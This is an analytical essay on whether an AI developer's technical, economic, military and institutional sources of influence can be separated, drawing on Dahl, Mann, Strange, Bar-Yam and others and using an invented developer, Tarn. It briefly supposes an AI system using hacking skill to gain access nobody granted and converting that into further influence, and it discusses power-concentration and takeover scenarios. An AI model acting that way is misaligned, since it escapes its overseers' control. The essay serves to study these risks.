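# Separating the technical, economic, military and institutional sources of an AI developer's influence

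## What counts as a developer's influence and where it comes from

AI developers are the companies that train large AI models, such as the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Their decisions change what governments, markets, armed forces and the public do. Observers attribute this influence to the quality of the models, the money behind them, contracts with defence ministries, and founders' access to senior officials. These four sources may not be separate, since a defence contract also brings in money, and money buys the chips used to train better models. Whether they are separate matters to any government that wants to limit a developer, because it has to choose what to limit.

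Influence needs a definition first, because people who call a company "powerful" often mix up what it owns with what it gets others to do.

### Influence as a relation

Discussions of power commonly start with the political scientist Robert Dahl, as does at least one measure for AI, the AI Power Disparity Index. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He also used "influence" and "control" for this relation when it suited him. In his example, a man on a street corner "commands" passing drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but he has no power over them because they would have kept right anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

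Dahl broke the claim that A has power over B into four parts. The base is everything A could draw on, which for an American president includes patronage, the veto and popularity with voters. The base has no effect until A uses it, and the means is how A does so, such as by threatening a veto. The scope is the set of B's actions that change, and the amount is how much more likely those actions become. For an AI developer, a large computing cluster would belong to the base, an offer of early access to a new model would be the means, and a ministry's decision to drop a reporting rule would fall within the scope.

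Dahl wrote the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x, if A does w) − P(B does x, if A does not do w)

If a student has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, and a 99 in 100 chance once his professor threatens to fail him, the professor's M is 0.98, the difference between the two chances. If the professor only asks politely and the chance stays at 1 in 100, M is zero. M measures the effect of one means on one response, so a company with enormous resources can still score zero on a particular decision. Holsti makes a similar complaint in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations*, where he argues that writers on foreign affairs who use "power" for a country's armed forces are describing its military capability, not how much influence it has.

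Dahl also saw no valid way to combine scope, the number of people affected and the change in probability into a single scale. He could get ten students to an exam on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police could stop about half of the students who parked near his office from overstaying. He thought no one could say which of them had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. The same problem arises with AI developers, since one might determine a single clause in an export rule while another shifts the opinions of millions of users very slightly. Lazar (2024) points out in *Automatic Authorities* that a tiny effect on each voter can become a large one in an evenly divided electorate.

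The harder part of the formula to establish is what B would have done anyway. When Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by their influence over votes between 1946 and 1954, they had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself. This made a senator look very influential if he simply guessed how the majority would go and voted with it. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon. Anyone who credits a developer with a policy because its lobbyists supported it risks the same mistake. The rankings also changed with the subject. Senators Millikin and Byrd were in the high group on taxes and the low group on foreign policy.

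Critics have held that Dahl's approach misses less visible kinds of influence. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed to the ability to keep a proposal from coming up at all, and Steven Lukes to the shaping of what people want. Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, replies that they were objecting to the way Dahl measured influence in a study of New Haven, and that Dahl's 1957 definition covers both cases. This seems right, because a legislature that does not debate a bill it would otherwise have debated has changed its behaviour. An official who drops a plan because he expects a developer to object is a harder case, since the developer has done nothing. Dahl covered this case in 1976, when he revised his definition to start from the preferences of A, the party exerting influence. The revision matters for AI because a ministry that relies on one supplier may do what the supplier wants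 without being threatened.

Philosophers also distinguish "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is the capacity to bring something about, such as training a model that finds flaws in software. "Power over" is a relation to someone else, as when a ministry changes its rules because a developer asked. Theorists disagree about whether "power over" is just one kind of "power to", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) describes. Influence in Dahl's sense is "power over", but much of what a developer owns initially gives it only "power to".

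### The four sources

A source of influence is a resource or position that a developer can draw on, roughly what Dahl called a base. Most of the sources people cite are technical, economic, military or institutional. These four categories partly match the ideological, economic, military and political sources of power that the sociologist Michael Mann identified.

The **technical source** consists of capable models and the computing power, data, staff and know-how that produce them. Computing power is the easiest of these to measure. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

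The **economic source** is revenue, capital, market share, and the dependence of customers and suppliers. Size alone gives a company little influence, and Hadshar (2025), in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no company earns as much as 1% of GDP. Dependence probably matters more. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, describes how control of cloud services, models and distribution can make it hard for smaller firms and public institutions to leave their suppliers. A public office that can't easily leave has a reason to accept new terms it would otherwise refuse.

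The **military source** is armed forces' dependence on a developer's systems, or the developer's own capacity to cause or prevent physical or cyber harm. On 31 August 2026, US defence officials announced that two more commercial models had arrived on the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

Developers rarely command force, since they have no troops and do not choose targets. Their military influence comes mostly from the military's dependence on them and from their terms of access, meaning the uses they permit. OpenAI says that its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Such terms give a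 supplier less influence when the military has alternatives. The Pentagon has three companies' models on one portal, so it can turn to another when one refuses a job, and Dahl's M shrinks accordingly, unless all three hold to the same terms. Developers could come to command force directly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers scenarios in which people at the companies that build an automated military take control of it, or even a non-state actor builds such a force from scratch, though nobody has documented a case of either.

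The **institutional source** covers legal rights, official roles, access to officials, a part in setting standards, and recognised authority. For example, Elon Musk, whose businesses include the maker of Grok, gained an official role on 30 September 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth named him a co-director of Project Meridian, a 120-day Pentagon study of the weapons and technologies that future wars may require. MeriTalk's *Watchdogs Sue Pentagon to Halt Project Meridian Until Legal Compliance* (2026) reports that three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, alleging that the Pentagon had ignored the law on federal advisory committees.

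### The same headings for an AI system

The four headings also apply to an AI system, as distinct from the company that made it. In one setting, a model might answer questions in a chat window. In another, the same model might have a company's payment account, the ability to change software that a hospital runs on, and standing authority to approve requests. Its capabilities are identical in both settings, and most of the difference in its influence comes from the money, permissions and access that people have given it.

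Some of the influence exercised through an AI system may belong to the system rather than its developer. Lazar's rough test is that a system itself has power over someone if it can substantially affect that person, could do otherwise, and is not under the effective control of some other agent. A model that follows fixed rules fails this test, so it is a tool, and the influence belongs to whoever set the rules. When a chatbot refuses to produce an image of a celebrity, it removes an option from the user, which Lazar counts as a way of governing users. He also considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly clear cases of systems that themselves exercise power over their users. *The Digital Gorilla (2026)* also treats AI as an actor in its own right, whose most obvious power for now is over knowledge and narrative. The test is hard to apply because "effective control" comes in degrees and a developer can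 retrain or withdraw a model.

An operator can usually cancel an AI system's payment account without changing its capabilities. But a system that was good enough at breaking into computers might use that skill to get access nobody had granted, and thereby obtain its other sources of influence. Using one source to obtain another is called *conversion*.

### Three senses of "separable"

Tarn, an invented developer, has a leading model, large revenue, a defence contract and a seat on a government advisory body. Someone who asks whether its sources of influence are separable could mean any of three things.

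The sources are *separable in definition* if an analyst can describe and identify each one without counting the same thing under two headings. Two of Tarn's assets are hard to assign to a single source.

| Tarn's asset | Main heading | Second heading |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model | Technical | Military, if it can find and exploit flaws in software |
| Large revenue | Economic | None, until Tarn spends it on something else |
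| Defence contract | Military, through the army's reliance on Tarn | Economic, through the payments |
| Advisory seat | Institutional | None, unless it leads to contracts |

An analyst can split Tarn's army contract by counting the payments as economic influence and the army's reliance as military influence. An analyst who includes the payments in Tarn's revenue and also cites the contract's dollar value as evidence of military influence counts the same money twice.

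The sources of influence are harder to separate in real cases than in Tarn's. According to El Cronista's *Weapons wish list* (2026), SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has collected more than $8 billion in defence contracts so far in 2026, mostly for building and launching military satellites, while Musk co-leads Project Meridian. The payments are economic, the reliance on the satellites is military and Musk's role is institutional, but the groups that sued object to the combination. The Pentagon answers that MITRE, the nonprofit that manages the study, is responsible for its analysis, and that conflict-of-interest safeguards apply. A person can also fall under two headings. The Straits Times' *OpenAI taps former US army secretary Dan Driscoll for national security role* (2026) reports that OpenAI hired Driscoll in November 2026 to advise its leaders and help its teams understand what national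 security organisations need. He brings know-how and, presumably, acquaintances in government.

*Separable in cause* means that one source can change while the others stay the same. If the army cancels Tarn's contract, the model is still as good as it was, and Tarn keeps the advisory seat unless somebody acts to remove it. Revenue falls by the amount of the payments, which may be trivial for a company of Tarn's size. If a rival instead releases a much better model, Tarn's revenue might hold up for a year while its customers serve out their contracts, and then drop. Whether two sources are separable in cause therefore depends on the period considered, and a claim that they are should specify that period.

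*Separable in amount* means that the sources' separate contributions add up to the whole influence. Suppose Tarn wants a ministry to adopt its preferred test for new models. In invented figures, the chance of adoption is 10% if Tarn has neither the leading model nor the advisory seat, 20% with only the model, 15% with only the seat, and 60% with both. On Dahl's measure, the model alone adds 0.10 and the seat alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.50. The extra 0.35 is *interaction*: the seat lets Tarn tell the ministry about its model, and the model gives the ministry a reason to listen. Sources can therefore be separable in cause without being separable in amount. The government could remove Tarn from the advisory body without touching its model, but this would lower the chance of adoption by 0.40, much more than the 0.05 that the seat adds alone.

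### Why it matters for catastrophic risk

Some researchers worry that AI could give a very small group lasting control over everyone else. Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain enough economic, political, military or epistemic power (control over facts and knowledge) "to severely disempower a majority of people". The disempowerment must also be structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only grows very rich with AI does not meet this definition. Hadshar's forum post *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration* describes the scenario more briefly as a small group of humans amassing huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else.

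If the sources of a developer's influence arise independently of each other, limiting one of them may be enough to contain the developer. A government could cap its computing power, or keep it out of weapons work, and expect the limit to hold. If the developer can easily convert one source into another, it can make up the loss. For example, it can use revenue to hire former officials, whose advice helps it win contracts that pay for more computing power.

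*Artificial Intelligence (2026)*, a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, draws on two earlier arguments that economic power can become political power. Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can turn its smaller partners' dependence on trade into political power. Zingales argued in 2017 that a firm which dominates its market is both more able and more eager to gain political influence. Hirschman's argument fits AI developers only loosely, since a company's own government can tax it, regulate it or take it to court, and Zingales's fits better. The paper also finds that concentration rises upstream from the models towards their inputs, so a limit on models alone would miss the more concentrated layers.

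Even if a developer could easily convert one kind of influence into another, that would not be enough for a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* argues that concentrated influence alone does not establish one, and that an explanation is also needed of how the influence becomes harmful and why the available correction mechanisms fail. Those mechanisms may be weakened if a developer can turn money into official roles, because it may then gain a say over the bodies that are supposed to correct it. Project Meridian is a small test of whether such correction works. On 23 November 2026 a federal judge called the panel's activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the preservation of its records, but she has not decided whether the advisory-committee law applies, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*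 (2026). The panel's recommendations are due on 28 January 2027, whether or not she has ruled by then.

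## Social theories that divide power by source

Among social theories that divide power by source, Michael Mann's four sources are the closest match to the technical, economic, military and institutional list. They are also a good test of what such a list can do, because Mann applied them to most of human history over four volumes.

### Mann's four networks

In *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann (1986) distinguishes ideological, economic, military and political power. He recalls in a preface to the 2012 edition that he began by comparing two three-part models, Max Weber's class, status and party, and the economic, ideological and political levels used by some Marxists of the time. Neither model treated military power as a separate source. Many of Mann's friends on the left attributed the nuclear arms race to the struggle between capitalism and communism, but he thought it was more like earlier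 contests between great powers, so he made military power a fourth source.

The sociologist Domhoff sets out Mann's definitions of the four sources of power in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power belongs to organisations that deal in meaning, norms and ritual, such as the Catholic Church. Economic power comes from extracting, transforming, distributing and consuming what nature supplies. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power is the state's regulation of a territory, which includes making rules and settling disputes. Mann chose these four because each offers a distinctive way of organising people to reach their goals, whatever those goals are.

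Mann insists that the four sources of power are overlapping networks, "not dimensions, levels, or factors of a single social totality". An economist who splits a country's growth into the parts due to labour and capital treats them as factors of one whole, but Mann's networks have no common whole because they cover different areas. In medieval Europe the Church reached across many kingdoms, while a king's government did little beyond guarding its borders and settling some disputes. By about 1150 to 1250, merchants and artisans had their own institutions, which were more independent than any in other civilisations. An army could carry enough food to march only 50 or 60 miles, after which it had to live off the countryside. Mann holds that the four networks have rarely coincided in any period, so he rejects the idea of a single, bounded "society".

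If the power in a society does not form a whole, the four sources can't be shares of it, and a claim such as "40% of the power in this society is economic" is hard to defend. The objection has less force when the claim is about one decision, such as whether a ministry adopts the test for new models that Tarn, the invented developer, prefers. Any change Tarn makes to the probability of adoption is a whole that an analyst could at least try to divide among the four sources.

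Mann's model also has a different subject from the question about AI developers. In *The sources of social power revisited*, Mann (2006) says that he does not focus on the resources individuals hold, and contrasts his approach with Pierre Bourdieu's on this point. A list of what OpenAI or Google owns is closer to Bourdieu's subject than to Mann's, so Mann's historical evidence for his headings may not support using them to organize such a list.

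Mann has given two answers about how independent the four networks are of each other. In 2006 he wrote that they have some causal autonomy, but are too closely entwined for this to amount to "logics of development". In 2022 he told Adereth, in *An interview with Michael Mann*, that each source does have its own logic of development, though they interact in ways nobody can predict. The historian Tooze, in *Empires at War*, also describes them as governed by their own logics. The weaker claim of 2006 fits Mann's own history better. Between 1302 and 1315, for example, infantry with spears in close formation beat mounted nobles in a series of battles. Nobles who had relied on their own military strength now needed a standing army, and turned to the state to raise one. Large guns that could destroy castles followed. According to Domhoff's account of Mann, only states with large armies could then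 survive, and only states that won the loyalty of lords and merchants could afford them. The change started in the military network and then reshaped the political and economic ones, so the sources were causally separable for perhaps a few years, but not for a century.

Mann still ranks the four sources. Schroeder, in the *Introduction* to *An Anatomy of Power* (2006), a book of essays on Mann's work, reports that Mann considers military and economic power the main causes of change in modern Europe up to the end of the Napoleonic Wars. Part of his evidence is the taxes and manpower that states devoted to war, which peaked at the end of that period. These figures measure how much states put into military power, but Mann has to use historical judgement to decide what fraction of the resulting change it caused. He calls his work "more of a model than a hard theory", and one of its uses is as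 a reminder to consider all four sources before explaining anything.

### Is military power a separate source?

Most theorists treat military power as one aspect of the state's power. Mann gives four historical reasons for separating them, which Domhoff lists:

- The original states had little or no military capability.
- Most states in history have not controlled all the armed forces within the territory they claimed to regulate.
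- Some armies have carried out conquests without being under the control of the state where they were based.
- Even where the state officially controls the military, it is usually separate from other state institutions, so military leaders can overthrow political ones.

The Italian sociologist Gianfranco Poggi objects to treating military power as a separate, fourth source in "Political power un-manned", his chapter in *An Anatomy of Power*. He defends the older division into economic, ideological and political power, which he distinguishes by the resource that someone controls. For political power, that resource is the means of violence, because a state's orders bind people only if the state can, in the last resort, force them to comply. If an analyst assigns violence to a fourth source, it becomes unclear how political power differs from any other kind of administration. Poggi accepts that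 generals sometimes use force for their own ends, but he sees this as a struggle within political power.

In his reply in the same volume, Mann keeps all four sources but narrows his definition of military power from a form of concentrated coercion to the social organisation of concentrated lethal violence. The earlier definition was too broad, since an employer who threatens to sack someone is also coercing them. He still defines political power as the centralised regulation of a territory. Most of that regulation, such as registering land or collecting taxes, does not involve killing anyone.

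Poggi's argument shows that political power usually depends on force, but this dependence doesn't make them the same thing. Governments also depend on revenue, yet Poggi still treats economic power as separate from political power.

Mann's historical cases vary in strength. A feudal lord with his own knights often held his own court as well, so a king who failed to control all the armed men in his kingdom may simply have shared political power with many small rulers who each had military power too. Coups show that an army is a distinct organisation, but they are also ambiguous evidence because the officers who carry them out usually want to govern. The early states are better evidence. Domhoff writes that they coordinated activities and had close ties to religious institutions, and that organised violence came later. Someone who agrees with Poggi could answer that a body with no means of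 enforcement was not yet a state, which would make the dispute mostly about the definition of "state".

More recent cases avoid that problem. The Finnish sociologist Heiskala (2015) cites Western Europe and Japan after the Second World War, along with the Roman Empire, as places where political and military control were separate. The governments in Tokyo and Bonn held political power but relied heavily on American forces for defence. They kept their own police, so they depended on another country only for defence against foreign states. I think this is enough to support Mann's claim that political and military power can be separate, though it doesn't show that either works well without the other.

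If military power means lethal violence, as in the new definition, a company whose models help an army plan its supplies has none. The army has the military power, and the company has a customer that depends on it, which Mann would presumably call economic power. The military source of a developer's influence is therefore broader than Mann's military power, because it includes armed forces' dependence on the developer. It is still useful to separate this source from the institutional one, because Tarn could lose its army contract and keep its advisory seat.

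### Organisations that hold several kinds of power

In Mann's theory, an organisation can have more than one kind of power. He writes of "the promiscuity of organizations and functions", meaning that the networks fuse and borrow from each other. According to Domhoff, he describes medieval European states as narrowly political and states in modern capitalist societies as both political and economic. Even the small government of 1505 issued coins, regulated trade across its borders, administered justice and fought occasional wars, all for what was probably less than 1% of national wealth. Schroeder adds that, in Mann's account, the state became more entangled with the other sources of power as its functions grew.

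Mann keeps the four sources separate, even though organisations mix them, because they sort kinds of power, and an organisation can have more than one kind. The distinctions also let him describe this mixing. For example, the claim that states were once narrowly political and later became economic as well makes sense only if "political" and "economic" mean different things. Marxists, who trace political power to the ownership of production, would drop at least one of the dividing lines.

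Mann's model is very hard to refute, because it fits both a purely military organisation and one that combines all four kinds of power. Mann reports that some social scientists have criticised him for not testing hypotheses derived from general theories. He replies that the only propositions true of all societies are banalities. He may be right, but a model that fits every mixture of power can't be used to work out how much of a particular mixture is economic.

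### Russell's energy and Strange's structures

In *Power: A New Social Analysis* (1938), Bertrand Russell argued that power is the fundamental concept of social science, as energy is of physics. Like energy, power takes several forms, including wealth, armaments, civil authority and influence over opinion, and no one form is the source of all the others. Russell hoped that social scientists would eventually find laws for how each form turns into another.

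Russell was arguing partly against Marx. He pointed out that economic power depends on property law, and that the law depends on public opinion and on the ability to defend territory. He also described how opinion and force can alternate. A few people adopt a creed through persuasion alone, then use force to make sure everyone else hears the right propaganda. Eventually most people sincerely believe the creed, and force is no longer necessary.

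This is a good description of conversion, but the comparison with energy doesn't hold for amounts. Physicists know how much heat a given amount of mechanical work produces, and the total energy stays the same. Money and official positions have no such exchange rate. Of two donors who gave the same amount, one may become an ambassador and the other may get a photograph with the president. The total amount of power isn't fixed either, since a company that advises a ministry on AI may gain standing there without giving up any of its computing power. If power behaved like energy, an analyst could convert every source into one unit and add them up, which would settle whether they are separable in amount. Domhoff uses the comparison only to say that power has no single primary form.

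Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, divided power differently in *States and Markets* (1988). She was interested in structural power, the ability to shape the conditions under which others have to act, as distinct from the power to get someone to do a particular thing. She found it in four structures:

- **Security:** who protects people, from what, and on what terms.
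- **Production:** who decides what gets made, by whom and by what methods.
- **Finance:** who can create credit and decide who receives it.
- **Knowledge:** what people know and believe, and who controls access to it.

Strange pictured the structures as the faces of a tetrahedron, each touching the other three, and treated none as always the most important. Her list splits Mann's economic power into production and finance. This split is useful for AI because a developer with modest sales can still raise enormous sums from investors who expect it to grow. Its position would then depend more on investors' confidence than on its customers.

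The three lists match the sources of a developer's influence only roughly:

| Source of a developer's influence | Mann | Russell | Strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | None | None | Knowledge, in part |
| Economic | Economic | Wealth | Production and finance |
| Military | Military | Armaments | Security |
| Institutional | Political, in part | Civil authority, in part | No separate structure |
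| No heading | Ideological | Influence over opinion | Knowledge, in part |

The institutional row is only a partial match, because a developer doesn't govern a territory. It can advise the people who do, or help write their standards, which gives it some influence over how they use political power. Strange has no separate structure for this because she looked for political authority in all four of her structures.

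The bottom row shows a gap in the list made for developers. Suppose millions of people ask a chatbot about a disputed election, and its answers make them slightly more likely to accept the result. Mann would call this ideological power. On Schroeder's reading, Mann holds that ideas have an effect only if an organisation or network carries them, and a chatbot with millions of users seems to meet that condition. An analyst who has only the technical, economic, military and institutional headings must list the effect under the quality of the model or the company's recognised authority, or leave it out. Listing it under both model quality and authority would count it twice.

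### Is technology a source or a multiplier?

Conversely, Mann's list includes ideology but omits technology. Heiskala (2016), in *The evolution of the sources of social power, and some extensions*, asks whether Mann's classification is the most suitable for analysing our own time, and proposes expanding it to natural, artefactual, cultural, economic, military and political power. Artefacts are things people make, so "artefactual" power gives technology its own category.

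Mann says that innovations such as literacy, coinage and fossil fuels extended humanity's collective powers, and that they almost never disappear once people have adopted them. Collective power, an idea he takes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons, is the power people gain over nature or third parties by cooperating, as distinct from the power one person has over another. On this view, a new technology makes people more capable, and the four existing networks determine who benefits.

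The guns that destroyed castles fit this picture, since the states that could pay for artillery gained far more from it than the craftsmen who made it. But Schroeder finds a weakness in Mann's account of the industrial revolutions. To the extent that Mann treats them as truly revolutionary, he has to explain them by science and technology, which Schroeder regards as forces from outside society. Mann's theory of four sources then relies on a fifth factor to explain one of the biggest changes it covers. Heiskala's extra heading would at least include that factor in the theory.

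A source adds to a developer's influence even when the other sources are absent, while a pure multiplier only makes other sources more effective. In the invented figures for Tarn, the leading model alone raised the ministry's chance of adopting Tarn's preferred test from 10% to 20%, so it was a source for that decision. If the model had been a pure multiplier, the chance would have stayed at 10% until Tarn also had the advisory seat. The model was also a multiplier, because it made the seat more effective.

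Examples of purely technical influence are hard to think of. Customers' dependence on a model counts as economic influence, and a model's ability to break into computer networks counts as military. The clearest technical example is probably a government that changes its plans because a model exists, even though it has not bought the model and the developer has asked it for nothing.

Tarn's influence also depends on whether its rivals have equally good models. If they all do, the ministry has no special reason to listen to Tarn, although AI may affect the ministry's work more than ever. Mann's examples are inventions that spread widely, which may be why technology looks like a multiplier in his history. If a developer has a long lead over its rivals, it makes sense to list technology as a source of its power for as long as the lead lasts. But the lead may depend on money for chips and staff,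 so the technical source isn't necessarily causally independent of the economic one.

### Separate types of power and separate hands

An analyst could distinguish the sources of power, such as Mann's four, even if one person held all of them. *Power and Leadership*, by the physicist Bar-Yam (2018), examines both how to distinguish the types of power and what happens when a society divides them among different people.

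Bar-Yam defines power as the transfer of decisions from a follower to a leader, and derives Mann's four types from the follower's motives. People hand over decisions to gain the benefits they expect from belonging to a group with someone in charge (political power), to avoid a threatened harm (military), to receive a payment (economic), or because their values have changed (ideological). Mann deliberately avoided deriving his list from human motives, so Bar-Yam's argument for the same four types is new. However, it doesn't cleanly separate threats from payments. As Bar-Yam acknowledges, a worker who would starve without a wage is under something very much like a threat.

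He describes a society with one line for each group of people. A dictatorship with a million citizens might contain this line:

(1000000, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1)

The first number is the size of the group and the second is its label. The other four show who has political, military, economic and ideological power over it, in that order. Here the ruler is 1 and the army is 2. The citizens, group 3, answer to the army in military matters and to the ruler in everything else. In a similar dictatorship with an independent clergy, the last entry would be the clergy's number. The notation gives each type of power its own position, but different groups hold those types only if the numbers in those positions differ. Bar-Yam allows for weights where several leaders share power over one group but does not estimate any, so the notation shows who has power but not how much.

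Bar-Yam claims that the types of power have separated over time. During the Pax Romana, the long period of relative peace under the Roman emperors, Caesar held all four types and his subjects considered him a god. In an idealised modern democracy, different groups lead in politics, the armed forces, business and religion. Bar-Yam suggests that this separation gives societies a "fitness" advantage in some contexts, through a process similar to natural selection. He reasons that complicated societies need specialised leaders, and that no single ruler can manage everything well.

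Bar-Yam supports this with illustrations from what he calls consensus historical narratives, mainly a contrast between Rome and modern states. He notes that Rome spent 70% of its budget on the military and 15% on the dole, while the United States spends 20% of its federal budget on the military. These figures suggest that Rome was more coercive, but they don't show that separating powers helped any country survive. Bar-Yam does not attempt to test that claim, which would require a record of who held each type of power in a large set of states and a comparison of how long those states lasted or how well they did.

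Some of his own examples count against this. He attributes the size and duration of the Roman system to the stability of its concentrated power. He also says that one type of power dominates in several countries today: political power in China, economic power in the United States, military power in Egypt and religious power in Iran. Yet China and the United States compete well with other states. Both might do even better with more separation, but the paper has no evidence on whether they would.

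Bar-Yam's claim is no more than a reasonable hypothesis, and Mann's work gives further reasons to doubt it. Mann denies that human societies evolve from lower to higher forms. Domhoff, drawing on Mann, argues that large states have been in contact for so long that there are too few independent cases for meaningful comparison. If so, the large test that Bar-Yam's claim needs might be impossible even in principle.

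Bar-Yam describes two ways the separation between economic and political power can break down. In regulatory capture, economic leaders gain control over policy, while in corruption, political leaders use their position to extract money from business. A developer that writes the rules for its own industry would be an example of capture, and one that has to pay an official for a licence would be a victim of corruption. Money passes from a company to the government's side in both cases, but any attempt to limit the developer needs to take into account which side has control, because a rule against payments would restrain the developer in the first case and protect it in the second.

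He also expects leaders of every type to try to gain control over the others. Economic leaders do this by buying them out or providing them with resources. A law that bars AI companies' executives from official posts would give other people control of the institutional source as soon as it took effect. But the companies could still fund whoever got the posts, unless the law addressed that too.

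## Arguments that the sources cannot be pulled apart

Several writers think the sources of power are too closely linked to separate, and they give four main reasons. First, one source converts easily into another. If a company gives up its official posts and then pays for someone else to hold them, for example, it has used its economic power to regain part of its institutional power. Second, the same small group of people often holds several of the sources. Third, the economy, culture and the state shape one another. Fourth, the line between economic and political power exists only because particular laws created it.

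### How well one source converts into another

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu distinguished three main forms of capital. Economic capital is money and property, cultural capital includes knowledge and qualifications, and social capital is what people can obtain through lasting relationships. Bourdieu held that the last two are ultimately disguised forms of economic capital. For instance, parents with money can keep a child in education for longer, and the child's degree then leads to a well-paid job.

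Bourdieu thought that money can buy some things immediately, but that others require relationships built long before they are needed, through visits, gifts and attention that do not look like payment. The delay turns a plain debt into gratitude. An official who would refuse a cheque from Tarn might still take a call from a Tarn executive who has been helpful for years.

Like Russell, Bourdieu compared conversion with the conservation of energy, but he also proposed measuring it in labour-time. To measure Tarn's advisory seat this way, an analyst would add the labour that earned the money to the labour that turned the money into a seat. If this worked, the seat would be economic power in another form, and listing it as a separate source would count the same labour twice.

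However, hours of labour measure the effort put into a conversion, while influence depends on the result. Two companies can spend equally long courting a ministry, and only one may get a seat. Bourdieu allowed for this, writing that people who receive favours may prove ungrateful, that disguising a payment raises the risk of losing it, and that a degree can lose value as it becomes less scarce. His account explains where Tarn's seat came from, but it doesn't follow that Tarn would lose the seat if its money ran out.

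The political scientist David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), was much more sceptical about conversion. He used the idea that resources have limited uses to explain "the paradox of unrealized power", such as the American failure in Vietnam against a far weaker opponent. In his view, the stronger side in such cases "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker", whereas the usual explanation is that it played a good hand badly. A resource helps to influence a particular actor on a particular matter, and may be useless for anything else. Bombers with nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack, but they may not help to rescue a captured ship at short notice. A resource can also become a liability. Baldwin's example is that threatening the voters of New Haven with nuclear attack would guarantee defeat in a mayoral election.

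Baldwin also thought that blaming poor conversion lets analysts avoid facing their own mistakes. If a developer with enormous revenue fails to stop a bill, someone who believes that money always converts into political influence can blame clumsy lobbyists. That may be right, but the legislators who mattered may also have wanted nothing that money could buy, in which case the developer never had the influence the analyst attributed to it.

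The usual term for ease of conversion is *fungibility*. Money is the standard for comparison because it lets the owner of an oil field sell it and buy a factory, while a country that can deter an atomic attack will struggle to exchange that ability for leadership of the Third World. *Power analysis encyclopedia entries* (2010) explains that fungibility matters to theorists because analysts can add up highly fungible resources into one index of overall power. Ray Cline, a former CIA official, built such an index in the 1970s. His formula added scores for population and territory, the economy and the armed forces, then multiplied the total by a score for strategy and will. The Soviet Union got 67.5 units and the United States 35. Baldwin objected that neither number shows whom the country could influence, or to do what.

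A developer's sources of influence would be easier to keep apart if it could not easily convert one into another, because a gain in one would not quickly spread to the rest. But Baldwin's argument is weakest for companies like Tarn. He accepted that some resources are more fungible than others, and expected money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats or promises to be among the more fungible. AI developers have a great deal of money and information. Conversion is probably also easier in some directions than others. Tarn can spend its revenue on chips, lawyers and former officials, but it can't use an advisory seat to pay for electricity.

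The political scientist Robert Art (1996), in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force*, defended a higher estimate for military power. He described two ways it affects matters other than war. One is spillover, as when American protection of Western Europe after 1945 made it easier for former enemies to trade with each other. The other is linkage, where a government deliberately ties protection to something else, such as an economic concession. Baldwin and Art continued the dispute in 1999 in *Force, fungibility, and influence* and *Force and fungibility reconsidered*.

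It is hard to deny that military power sometimes has these effects, and Baldwin's position doesn't depend on denying it. The issue is how reliably it has them, and at what cost, compared with money or diplomacy. Testimony to a US House hearing, *The Impact of National Defense on the Economy, Diplomacy, and International Order* (2018), makes a case close to Art's, that peaceful settlements become more likely when the possibility of force is in the background. The witness cited the legal scholar Philip Bobbitt's comparison of force and diplomacy to the two blades of a pair of scissors. This comparison illustrates interaction better than conversion, because the blades cut only together and neither turns into the other.

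Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, found statistical evidence that when countries' threats to disrupt trade become more credible, they engage and negotiate more with each other. This is a modest result, because a country can get another to negotiate without getting what it wants. They also found that countries whose relations are getting worse adjust their trade to build up economic power before a dispute, which looks like deliberate conversion, prepared in advance.

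Tarn could try both of Art's methods. Other ministries might trust Tarn because the army does (spillover). Tarn might also hint that it would assign fewer engineers to the army's system if another ministry adopted a rule Tarn disliked (linkage). Baldwin measures dependence by what a buyer would lose by going without the product. An army that could switch to a rival within a month would therefore depend little on Tarn, and the threat would mostly give it a reason to switch.

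### When the same people hold several sources

Converting one kind of power into another matters less if one group already holds every kind. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the American sociologist C. Wright Mills argued that the people at the top of three institutions made the most consequential decisions in the United States: two or three hundred giant corporations, the federal government and the military establishment. These people often came from the same families, schools and clubs. Mills did not think they were conspiring, and he suggested that many were unsure of their own roles. If he was right, limiting one of the three institutions might achieve little, because the people who ran the other two would have the motive and the means to undo the limit.

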